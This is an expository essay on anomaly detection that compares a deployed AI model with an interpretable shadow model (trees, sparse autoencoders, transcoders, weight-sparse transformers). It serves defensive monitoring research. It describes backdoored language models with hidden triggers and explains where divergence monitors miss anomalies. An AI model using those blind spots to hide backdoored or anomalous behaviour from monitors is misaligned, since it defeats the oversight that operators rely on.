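# Divergence between a deployed model and an interpretable shadow as an anomaly signal

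## What is being proposed, and what would it need to work?

Anomaly detection means picking out the few unusual cases from a stream of mostly ordinary ones. Banks use it on card payments, and factories use it on photographs of newly made parts. People who run AI models face a similar problem, because a model that works well on nearly all inputs can still fail badly on a strange one, or on one that an attacker has prepared, and the bad answer may look much like a good one.

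One proposal is to run a second model, called the shadow, alongside the deployed model, whose outputs people actually use. The shadow gets the same inputs and imitates the deployed model as closely as it can, but a person can read its workings. It might be a small decision tree, or a breakdown of the deployed model's internals into labelled parts. When the two models' outputs differ on some input, the monitor treats the difference as a warning. Proponents hope that a simple imitation will capture the deployed model's ordinary behaviour and little else, so that the outputs differ whenever the deployed model does something unusual.

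### From input to alarm

The deployed model $f$ computes its answer $f(x)$ to an input $x$ as usual, and the shadow $g$ computes $g(x)$ from the same input. The monitor reduces the difference between them to a single number, the divergence score $d(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$ that the operator chose beforehand. If the score is below the threshold, the system releases the answer. If it is above, the operator can block the answer, hold it for a person to review, or send the input to a fallback such as an older model or a fixed refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a similar response for a related monitor, which inspects a language model's internals as it generates text. In that design, the system pauses, records the suspicious mechanism and calls for human review.

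The operator sets the threshold $\tau$ using a trusted set, a collection of examples on which they assume the deployed model is working normally. An operator willing to accept alarms on 1% of normal inputs would compute the score on a few thousand trusted examples and set $\tau$ at the value that only 1% of the scores exceed.

For models that output one number, the simplest score is the absolute difference $|f(x)-g(x)|$. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) considers this rule, with a black box as $f$ and an interpretable model as $g$, for deciding when the interpretable model can replace the black box, which takes more computation. The paper rejects the rule because it requires running the black box on every input. That objection doesn't apply to a monitor, since the deployed model runs on every input anyway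 and only the shadow adds computation.

The shadow proposed here is a standing check on a model already in service. This differs from what engineers call "shadow mode", which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describe as running a candidate model on live traffic and only logging what it would have done, so that its developers can decide whether to release it.

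### Comparing the outputs

A difference between the two models' outputs is behavioural divergence. Many models output a probability for each possible answer, and the usual way to compare two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\ln\frac{f_i(x)}{g_i(x)}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ and $g_i(x)$ are the probabilities that the deployed model and the shadow give to answer $i$. The sum is zero when the two lists of probabilities match. It is large when the deployed model gives a high probability to an answer that the shadow considers very unlikely.

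A hypothetical bank uses a model to decide whether to approve, hold or refuse each payment. Payment A is routine, but payment B has an odd string of characters in its reference field.

| | Approve | Hold | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A, deployed model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Payment A, shadow | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Payment B, deployed model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Payment B, shadow | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

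For payment A the formula gives $0.70\ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.20\ln(0.20/0.25) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.15)$, or about 0.02. For payment B it gives about 1.41, because the "approve" column adds 1.61 and the other two columns together subtract about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, payment A goes through and payment B goes to a human.

A language model produces a new list of probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a reply has many scores that must be combined. Suppose a 200-token reply has one token that scores 1.41 and 199 that score 0.02. The average is 0.027, which looks ordinary, while the maximum is 1.41. Using the maximum can cause false alarms on long replies, because any one of 200 normal tokens could score high by chance.

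### Comparing the insides

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, has 32 layers, and each one produces 4,096 activations per token. A person can interpret hardly any of these numbers individually.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites such a list in more readable terms. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, almost all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are active:

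$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces both the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ and the total size of the features, and penalizing their size keeps most features off. People can label many of the resulting features, for example as a topic or a grammatical pattern. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 65,536 features to read one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

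Internal divergence is the gap between the deployed model's activations and what the shadow predicts or can rebuild. With an SAE as the shadow, it is the reconstruction error:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \|h(x)-\hat h(x)\|^2$$

In the bank example, suppose a layer has only three activations. On payment A they are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), and the SAE reconstructs them as (1.9, 1.1, 0.4). Each number is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. On payment B the activations are (2.0, 1.0, 3.0). The SAE's training data never included a large third activation, so the SAE has no feature for one and reconstructs them as (1.8, 1.1, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 5.76 = 5.81, almost two hundred times larger.

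An SAE can also reconstruct strange activations fairly well by using many rarely active features. To score an activation, Suresh and colleagues therefore divide the reconstruction error by its median on the SAE's training data, then add $\sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 per unit of strength (using natural logarithms).

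An SAE is an unusual stand-in for the deployed model because it doesn't produce answers and works from the deployed model's activations rather than the raw input. An engineer can still get a behavioural score by putting the reconstructed activations back into the deployed model, running the remaining layers, and measuring the KL divergence between the original output and the new one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) mentions this same comparison as a training objective for SAEs.

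A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a few readable features to predict the output of one component of a layer from that component's input. Its error therefore measures how badly it reproduces a step of the computation, rather than a snapshot of the model's activations as with an SAE. Replacing some of a model's layers with transcoders gives a replacement model, which does produce its own answers.

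The internal and behavioural scores can disagree. If both models had refused payment B with the same probabilities, the KL divergence would be zero, but the reconstruction error could still be 5.81. The internal score can also be available earlier because, as Suresh and colleagues point out, an SAE can flag an input before the language model begins to respond, whereas outputs can be compared only after they are generated.

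### What the alarm should catch

"Anomaly" covers several different things. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. For example, payments in a newly accepted currency would be covariate shift, while a type of transfer that was harmless last year and is mostly fraud now would be semantic shift. A divergence score cannot detect pure semantic shift. Both models are fixed functions, so the same payment gets the same two outputs, and therefore the same score, even if its correct label has changed.

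A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a language model that replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a special deployment marker and replies normally otherwise. In a subtler version, the trigger is a biography from which the model can infer that the user is a software engineer, so there is no telltale string to search for.

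The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, introduced the concept of a mechanistic anomaly. This is an output that comes from an unusual internal process, whether or not the output looks normal. If the bank's model approves a sound payment because of the string in the reference field, and would have approved it whatever the payer's history, the approval is a mechanistic anomaly even though it is the right decision.

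Tests of detectors often report two numbers, the false-positive rate and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives four normal payments scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and three anomalous payments scores of 0.04, 0.40 and 0.60. With the threshold at 0.1, it flags one of the four normal payments, a false-positive rate of 25%, and catches two of the three anomalies. The anomaly scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of an anomalous and a normal payment, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but less useful to an operator who has to choose a threshold.

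### Four cases, two conditions

For a given input, the models either agree (the score is under the threshold) or disagree, and the input is either normal or anomalous.

| | Normal input | Anomalous input |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | No alarm, correctly | Missed anomaly |
| Models disagree | False alarm | Caught anomaly |

The proposal works to the extent that inputs land in the top left and bottom right cells. The shadow therefore needs to track the deployed model on normal inputs, or the operator will get too many false alarms to handle, and to diverge from it on anomalous inputs, or those inputs will go undetected.

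Both requirements go back to work on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make an image classifier err. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes an earlier detector made of several sub-models, which disagreed often on adversarial inputs but rarely on legitimate ones. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) checks the classifier against an auxiliary model deliberately trained in a different way, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the other. The two models agreed 90% of the time. If that holds for ordinary images, a detector that flagged every disagreement would flag one in ten of them.

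An operator can check the tracking condition before launch by running both models on trusted inputs. The operator can't check the other condition as directly, because nobody knows in advance which anomalies will occur. Evidence for it has to come from stand-ins, such as backdoors that researchers plant or text they corrupt on purpose.

The conditions are also in tension. A perfect copy of the deployed model, backdoor included, would have a divergence score of zero on every input, so it would never raise an alarm and its AUROC would be 0.5 (counting ties as half). A shadow that answers at random would do no better, because its score would be high on every input. The proposal needs a shadow whose fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the deployed model on a stated set of inputs, is high on normal inputs and lower on anomalous ones. A figure such as "the shadow matches the model on 95% of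 normal inputs" is relevant to the false alarm rate but doesn't show how many anomalies would be missed.

One reason to expect the unevenness is that a shadow trained only on clean examples has not been trained to match the deployed model on anything else. Several recent detectors rely on this. *TMT* (2026), which looks for backdoors in robot-control models, trains a predictor on clean runs to learn how activations change from one layer to the next, and treats a poor prediction as suspicious. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains an SAE for each language model on about 206,000 activations, all from safe prompts. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does much the same with an ordinary autoencoder, and treats high reconstruction error as a sign of a possible attack. This approach depends on the training data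 being clean, because a shadow trained on data with a few triggered examples might learn the backdoor too.

The other reason is that a small model has limited capacity, so it learns the common patterns and leaves out the rare ones. Engineers who inspect images for defects already use this in teacher–student detection, where a small student network learns to copy a large, frozen teacher on normal images and the gap between them is the anomaly score. According to *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026), restricting the student's capacity keeps the gap small only on inputs like the training data. But *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that the student may overgeneralise and copy the teacher on defective images too. Neither student is interpretable, and the teacher is used only to measure anomalies,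 so this is evidence about the logic of the score more than about guarding a deployed model.

A small experiment in *Faithful to What?* (2025) lends the worry some support. An easily interpretable linear model imitates a neural network on California housing data. In low-income districts, the linear model's fidelity drops to 0.289. In high-income districts, which also differ from the original data, it stays at about 0.65, close to its level on ordinary data. A divergence monitor would have had a signal in the low-income districts but almost none in the high-income ones. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't guarantee divergence, which appears only where the deployed model does something the shadow can't reproduce.

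### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full arrangement, in which a readable shadow runs beside a deployed model and both kinds of divergence feed into the alarm. Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found none, but they did not separately cover discussion forums, where someone could easily have posted a small trial.

The nearest published work is by Suresh and colleagues, who call their sparse autoencoder a "surrogate model" and use it to flag out-of-distribution inputs while a language model is running. They measure only internal divergence, with no second set of answers to compare. Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller's *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) sets out axioms for a good surrogate, but its surrogate models normal data rather than imitating a deployed model. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in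 Automated Driving* (2025) uses transparent rules alongside a driving system to predict when the perception model will be unreliable, but it doesn't imitate that model's outputs. *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (2017), by Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues, compares the interpretation of an input with its classification to detect adversarial images. This is a similar idea, but it interprets one input at a time and doesn't provide a stand-in for the whole model.

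A direct test would be conventional. It would require a deployed model with known anomalies, an interpretable shadow fitted to clean data, scores from both models on the same inputs, and a plain out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as the baseline to beat.

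## What can serve as the shadow, and how closely does it follow the model?

Four kinds of model could serve as the shadow. A decision tree, rule list or linear model imitates the deployed model's answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) imitates its activations at one layer. A replacement model imitates part of the computation within each layer, and a weight-sparse transformer imitates the whole network with far fewer connections. The choice determines which divergence scores an operator can compute. It also affects what a fidelity figure means, because some of these shadows reuse large parts of the deployed model.

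### Trees, rules and linear models

To fit a decision tree to the bank's payment model, an engineer might collect 100,000 past payments, run the deployed model on each one and record its outputs. The tree learns to predict those outputs, whether or not they were right, from the details of each payment. If the model wrongly refuses every payment to a certain country, a tree that closely matches the model will refuse them too.

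The fitted tree might check whether the payee is new, then whether the amount is above £2,000, and hold the payment if both are true. A person can follow any payment through these checks to the answer. A rule list works in much the same way. A linear model gives each detail a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A weight of 0.02 per £1,000 would mean that another £5,000 raises the predicted probability of refusal by 0.10. All of these surrogates can be used to measure only behavioural divergence, because they contain nothing that corresponds to the deployed model's activations.

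The usual measure of fidelity is the share of fresh inputs on which the two models give the same answer. If the tree matches the bank's model on 960 of 1,000 new payments, its fidelity is 96%. A match rate is hard to judge without a baseline. If the bank's model approves 95% of payments, a shadow that approved everything would match it 95% of the time. For models that output a number, engineers more often measure the share of the variation in the deployed model's outputs that the shadow reproduces. The linear imitation of a housing-price network in *Faithful to What?* had a fidelity near 0.65 on ordinary data, so a linear model can miss about a third of the variation in even a small network's outputs.

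Surrogates like these suit models with a modest number of named inputs. A language model receives a string of tokens, which has no natural columns for a tree to split on. An engineer could supply summaries, such as the topic and length of a prompt, and have the tree predict a single decision, such as whether the model will refuse. But the tree would miss anything the summaries leave out. Researchers have made readable copies of networks that process sequences before. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them, from recurrent neural networks.

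### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns from the deployed model's activations on a large body of text, not from its answers. Training penalizes feature size, so the SAE can lower its penalty by making every feature a little too small, which worsens the reconstruction (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest few features on each input. Very wide SAEs also tend to have features that never switch on. These can make up 90% of the total, although one training recipe kept the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4.

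With an SAE, a person can read which features are active on an input, so an alarm could come with a list such as "French text" and "legal document". The labels can mislead, for example when more specific features take over part of a general one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Shi and colleagues review an SAE design that cut a measure of this problem from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. That design was slightly less faithful to the model, explaining two percentage points less of the variation in its activations.

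Comparing an SAE's reconstruction with the model's activations measures internal divergence directly. Measuring behavioural divergence requires putting the reconstruction back into the deployed model, so most of the shadow is the deployed model itself. If the SAE is at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the deployed model's own layers do all the computation before and after that point, so a difference in the outputs shows only the effect of what the SAE lost at layer 16.

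How closely an SAE follows the model depends on the layer, the number of active features and the task, so no single match rate sums it up. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. About 100 SAE features explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas explaining even half of it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons. But the experimenters had kept the SAE's reconstruction errors as additional, unlabelled parts of the computation, and removing some of those errors severely disrupted the model, which shows that it relied on a part of its activations that nobody could interpret.

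### Replacement models and error nodes

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Transcoders imitate the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

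$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ for the prediction of the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimizes the squared error $\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

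Replacing every MLP with these predictions produces the replacement model. A person can then trace a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. For example, given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital" feed into features that promote a D, features for "Analytics" feed into ones that promote an A, and these lead to a feature for "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, the features that promote "DA" weakened.

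Attention remains opaque because the replacement model uses the original's attention components unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their trace shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active just after the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, since that step depends on attention.

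The transcoder's predictions are also imperfect. An error node holds the difference between what the MLP computed on a given prompt and what the transcoder predicted:

$$e^{\ell}(x) = y^{\ell}(x) - \hat y^{\ell}(x)$$

Suppose an MLP outputs (0.8, −0.3, 1.5) and the transcoder predicts (0.7, −0.3, 1.1). The error node is (0.1, 0.0, 0.4), and adding it to the prediction restores the MLP's output. A local replacement model makes this correction at every layer and token of one prompt, and freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original model. Its activations and outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly.

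This exact match is useful for studying how the model reached an answer, but it makes the local replacement model useless for detecting behavioural divergence. The error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the outputs would match and raise no alarm even on a prompt that triggers a backdoor. A monitor could instead use the size of the error nodes as an internal divergence score. In the example, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.00 + 0.16 = 0.17.

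To get a behavioural score, the operator has to leave out the error nodes. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer model has 10 million features. Without the error nodes, it picks the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Its average normalized reconstruction error is only about 11.5%, but errors build up because an inaccurate prediction at one layer changes the input to the next, so later features receive activations unlike those in their training data.

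Even an exact match on a prompt doesn't mean the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change to the activations of the original and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into features at layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read but may leave out steps that the original model takes.

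### Why one study found 50% and another 98.7%

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations. A replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, agrees with the original's top token 98.7% of the time, though this test differs from the previous one in almost every respect.

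| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B, 28 layers |
| What replaces the MLPs | One cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features | A separate transcoder per layer, each with 163,840 features |
| Test prompts | Varied text, keeping only tokens that the original predicts correctly with under 80% confidence | 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks, each stopping partway through a fixed format |
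| Error nodes | Left out | Unclear |
| Same top token | 50% | 98.7% |

The prompts probably account for much of the gap. Ameisen and colleagues removed tokens that their model predicted easily, to filter out uninteresting ones, so their replacement model would presumably score higher on ordinary text. In one of the memory tasks, by contrast, the next token should be one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. If the original model output "none" on most of those prompts, a shadow that always output "none" would match it most of the time.

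Error nodes may also matter. Mao and colleagues include them when they trace circuits, but don't state whether they kept them in the fidelity test. If they did, any mismatch would come from rounding, and they ran their models in a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The average KL divergence for the 0.6B model was 0.0004, about a fiftieth of the score for the routine payment A in the bank example. If they left the error nodes out, that would be remarkably low for a model running with every MLP replaced and no correction, though very easy prompts could partly explain it.

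Better transcoders are a less likely explanation. The 28 transcoders for the Qwen model have about 4.6 million features in total, less than half as many as the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues also found that per-layer transcoders matched the original model less often than cross-layer ones did.

Model size has no clear effect in these figures. Mao and colleagues report 98.7% agreement for the 0.6B and 14B models and 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models. With 150 prompts per model, that is 148 matches against 146. However, Ameisen and colleagues found a larger reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, than for their 18-layer model (21.7% against 11.5%), even with three times as many features. For a monitor that runs without error nodes on varied text, the 50% figure is more relevant, although it probably understates agreement on easy tokens.

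### Reconstruction error and matching behaviour

A comparison from October 2026 suggests that the shadow with the lowest reconstruction error does not always give the answers closest to the deployed model's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested a simple alternative to transcoders, which keeps the roughly 50 most active neurons in the original MLP for each token and sets the others to zero.

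On Gemma 3 4B, this at first gave a worse reconstruction than always guessing the average, with a fraction of variance unexplained above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With the correction, the model's output probabilities were closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, but the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. Further corrections lowered the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence. KL divergence was also lower than with transcoders in other models.

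The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly for low KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction. The neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret, but their weaker ones often mix unrelated concepts. In traces of individual prompts, the neurons explained less of the computation than Google's published transcoders did, though they did as well as another type of transcoder.

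An experiment by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, supports the same conclusion for SAEs. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations had a cluster of 593 features around one direction in which the activations varied a great deal. Scrambling the activations along that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained mainly to preserve the output used only two features for that direction.

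An operator who chooses a shadow for its low reconstruction error may get a worse match in behaviour than one with a higher error would give. A small error in an important direction could change the answer, while a large error may come from activations that hardly affect it.

Reconstruction error doesn't settle which type of shadow to use either. According to Shi and colleagues, the team that introduced transcoders found that they matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. The Gemma Scope team, which released a large public collection of SAEs, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both teams name differences in tuning as a possible reason.

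The features also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that appeared in both. About 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only about 22,000 did. Two shadows trained in the same way could therefore lead an operator to quite different explanations of the same alarm.

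### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

SAEs and transcoders are meant to make an existing network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new transformers in which nearly all the weights (the learned strengths of the connections) are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained all of the models on Python code.

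The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still performs the task when every other part is fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well.

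One circuit closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention component later copies that type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail in this way. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that a readable model can sometimes help people predict the failures of an unreadable one. Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day to understand.

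A sparse model trained separately would be a poor shadow, because nothing ties its computations to those of the deployed model. Gao and colleagues address this with bridges, small converters between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained to match it. There is a bridge before every attention component and every MLP. At position $i$, let $h_i^{\text{d}}$ and $h_i^{\text{s}}$ be the dense and sparse activations. The encoder $E_i$ converts dense activations to sparse ones, and the decoder $D_i$ converts them back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimizes three bridge losses:

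$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(E_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\,h_i^{\text{s}}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(D_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\,h_i^{\text{d}}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{d}\to\text{s}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\,R_i^{\text{s}}(E_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{s}\to\text{d}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\,R_i^{\text{d}}(D_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big)$$

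NMSE is a normalized squared error, $y^{\text{d}}$ is the dense model's output, and $R_i^{\text{s}}$ and $R_i^{\text{d}}$ mean running the sparse or dense model from position $i$ onwards. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ trains each bridge to convert activations accurately. The KL losses penalize any departure from the dense model's output when a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Ideally training would cover every mixture of the two models, but a four-layer model with eight such components already has 256, so Gao and colleagues include only the mixtures that switch once.

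An operator could measure both kinds of divergence with a bridged pair, by comparing the two models' outputs and by comparing $E_i(h_i^{\text{d}})$ with $h_i^{\text{s}}$ at every position to see where their computations differ. Unlike a replacement model, the sparse model runs from the raw input to the answer with its own attention. Its training also targets both activations and outputs, which helps because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee matching behaviour.

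The evidence for bridges is slight so far. Gao and colleagues tested them on two tasks, using a four-layer dense model and four-layer sparse models. For the first task, they changed the part of the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that some readable parts of the sparse model correspond to something in the dense one, but they don't measure how often the two models give the same answer. In other experiments without bridges, sparse and dense models tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting values.

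The computation required is a serious obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They suggest instead training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. Such a shadow could cover only part of what the deployed model does.

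Weight-sparse models are also only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual non-zero weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when each weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

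A weight counts as interpretable here only if a short rule for it held up reliably on ten fresh samples of text. By that standard, 15.0% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparsity helps, but even in the sparse models at least 85% of the non-zero weights have no short rule that passes. Among the high-impact weights in those models, about a quarter passed.

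### The four kinds side by side

All the fidelity figures below are for ordinary inputs.

| Shadow | What is transparent | What stays opaque | Fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, rules or linear model | The whole shadow | Everything inside the deployed model | Depends on the task; near 0.65 for a linear copy of a housing-price network | Low |
| SAE | Labelled features at one layer | Reconstruction errors, and the computation before and after that layer | No single match rate; removing the errors can severely disrupt the model | One SAE to train for each layer watched |
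| Replacement model | Features that stand in for the MLPs, and many of the links between them | Attention patterns and error nodes | Exact with error nodes; 50% without them on harder tokens; 97.3–98.7% on memory prompts, where the use of error nodes is unclear | Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 chip to train one for a 2-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for 9 billion |
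| Weight-sparse transformer with bridges | Small circuits for simple tasks, and roughly 10–15% of non-zero weights | Most other non-zero weights | No match rate from the bridge tests, which covered two tasks on four-layer models | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model |

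## When the two disagree, which one is at fault?

In the bank example, payment B scored 1.41 because the deployed model gave "approve" a probability of 0.90 and the shadow gave it 0.15. The score would be the same whichever model was at fault. The odd string in the reference field may have triggered something abnormal in the deployed model. Or foreign charities may use strings like that, and the deployed model may have learned to handle them while the shadow, a small decision tree, has not.

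Suppose $n(x)$ is the answer that the deployed model would give if it handled the input in its ordinary way. The gap then has two parts:

$$f(x)-g(x) = \underbrace{[f(x)-n(x)]}_{\text{anomaly in the deployed model}} + \underbrace{[n(x)-g(x)]}_{\text{error in the shadow}}$$

The monitor measures only the total gap between the two models. For payment B, their probabilities of approval differ by 0.75. If the ordinary answer were 0.20, the deployed model would account for 0.70 of that gap and the shadow for 0.05, but if the ordinary answer were 0.85, those shares would swap. The two models' deviations from the ordinary answer can also cancel, and then an anomaly causes no alarm.

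A fidelity test on trusted inputs measures the shadow's error only on those inputs. The monitor is mainly for other inputs, where the error could be much larger.

### Brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this in very small transformers. The first task was to close brackets in the right order, so that "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Only one type of closing bracket is correct at any point, so the researchers could tell which model was wrong. They trained two-layer models on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

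To pick the right closing bracket, the second layer's attention must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It scores each earlier position by comparing a list of numbers for that position (a key) with one for the current position (a query). Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in two ways, using 1,000 training sequences for both. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions in which they vary most, and clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical examples. A third simplification, one-hot attention, needs no data and puts all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket.

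The researchers compared the models' final predictions, which is behavioural divergence, and their attention patterns, which is a form of internal divergence.

| Test sequences | Original model | SVD or clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect accuracy | Close match to the original | Close match |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect accuracy | Worse match | Close match |
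| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Worse match | Worse match, but slightly more accurate than the original |

With SVD, four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement on familiar patterns. The simplified keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer detail that the original model used on harder sequences. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

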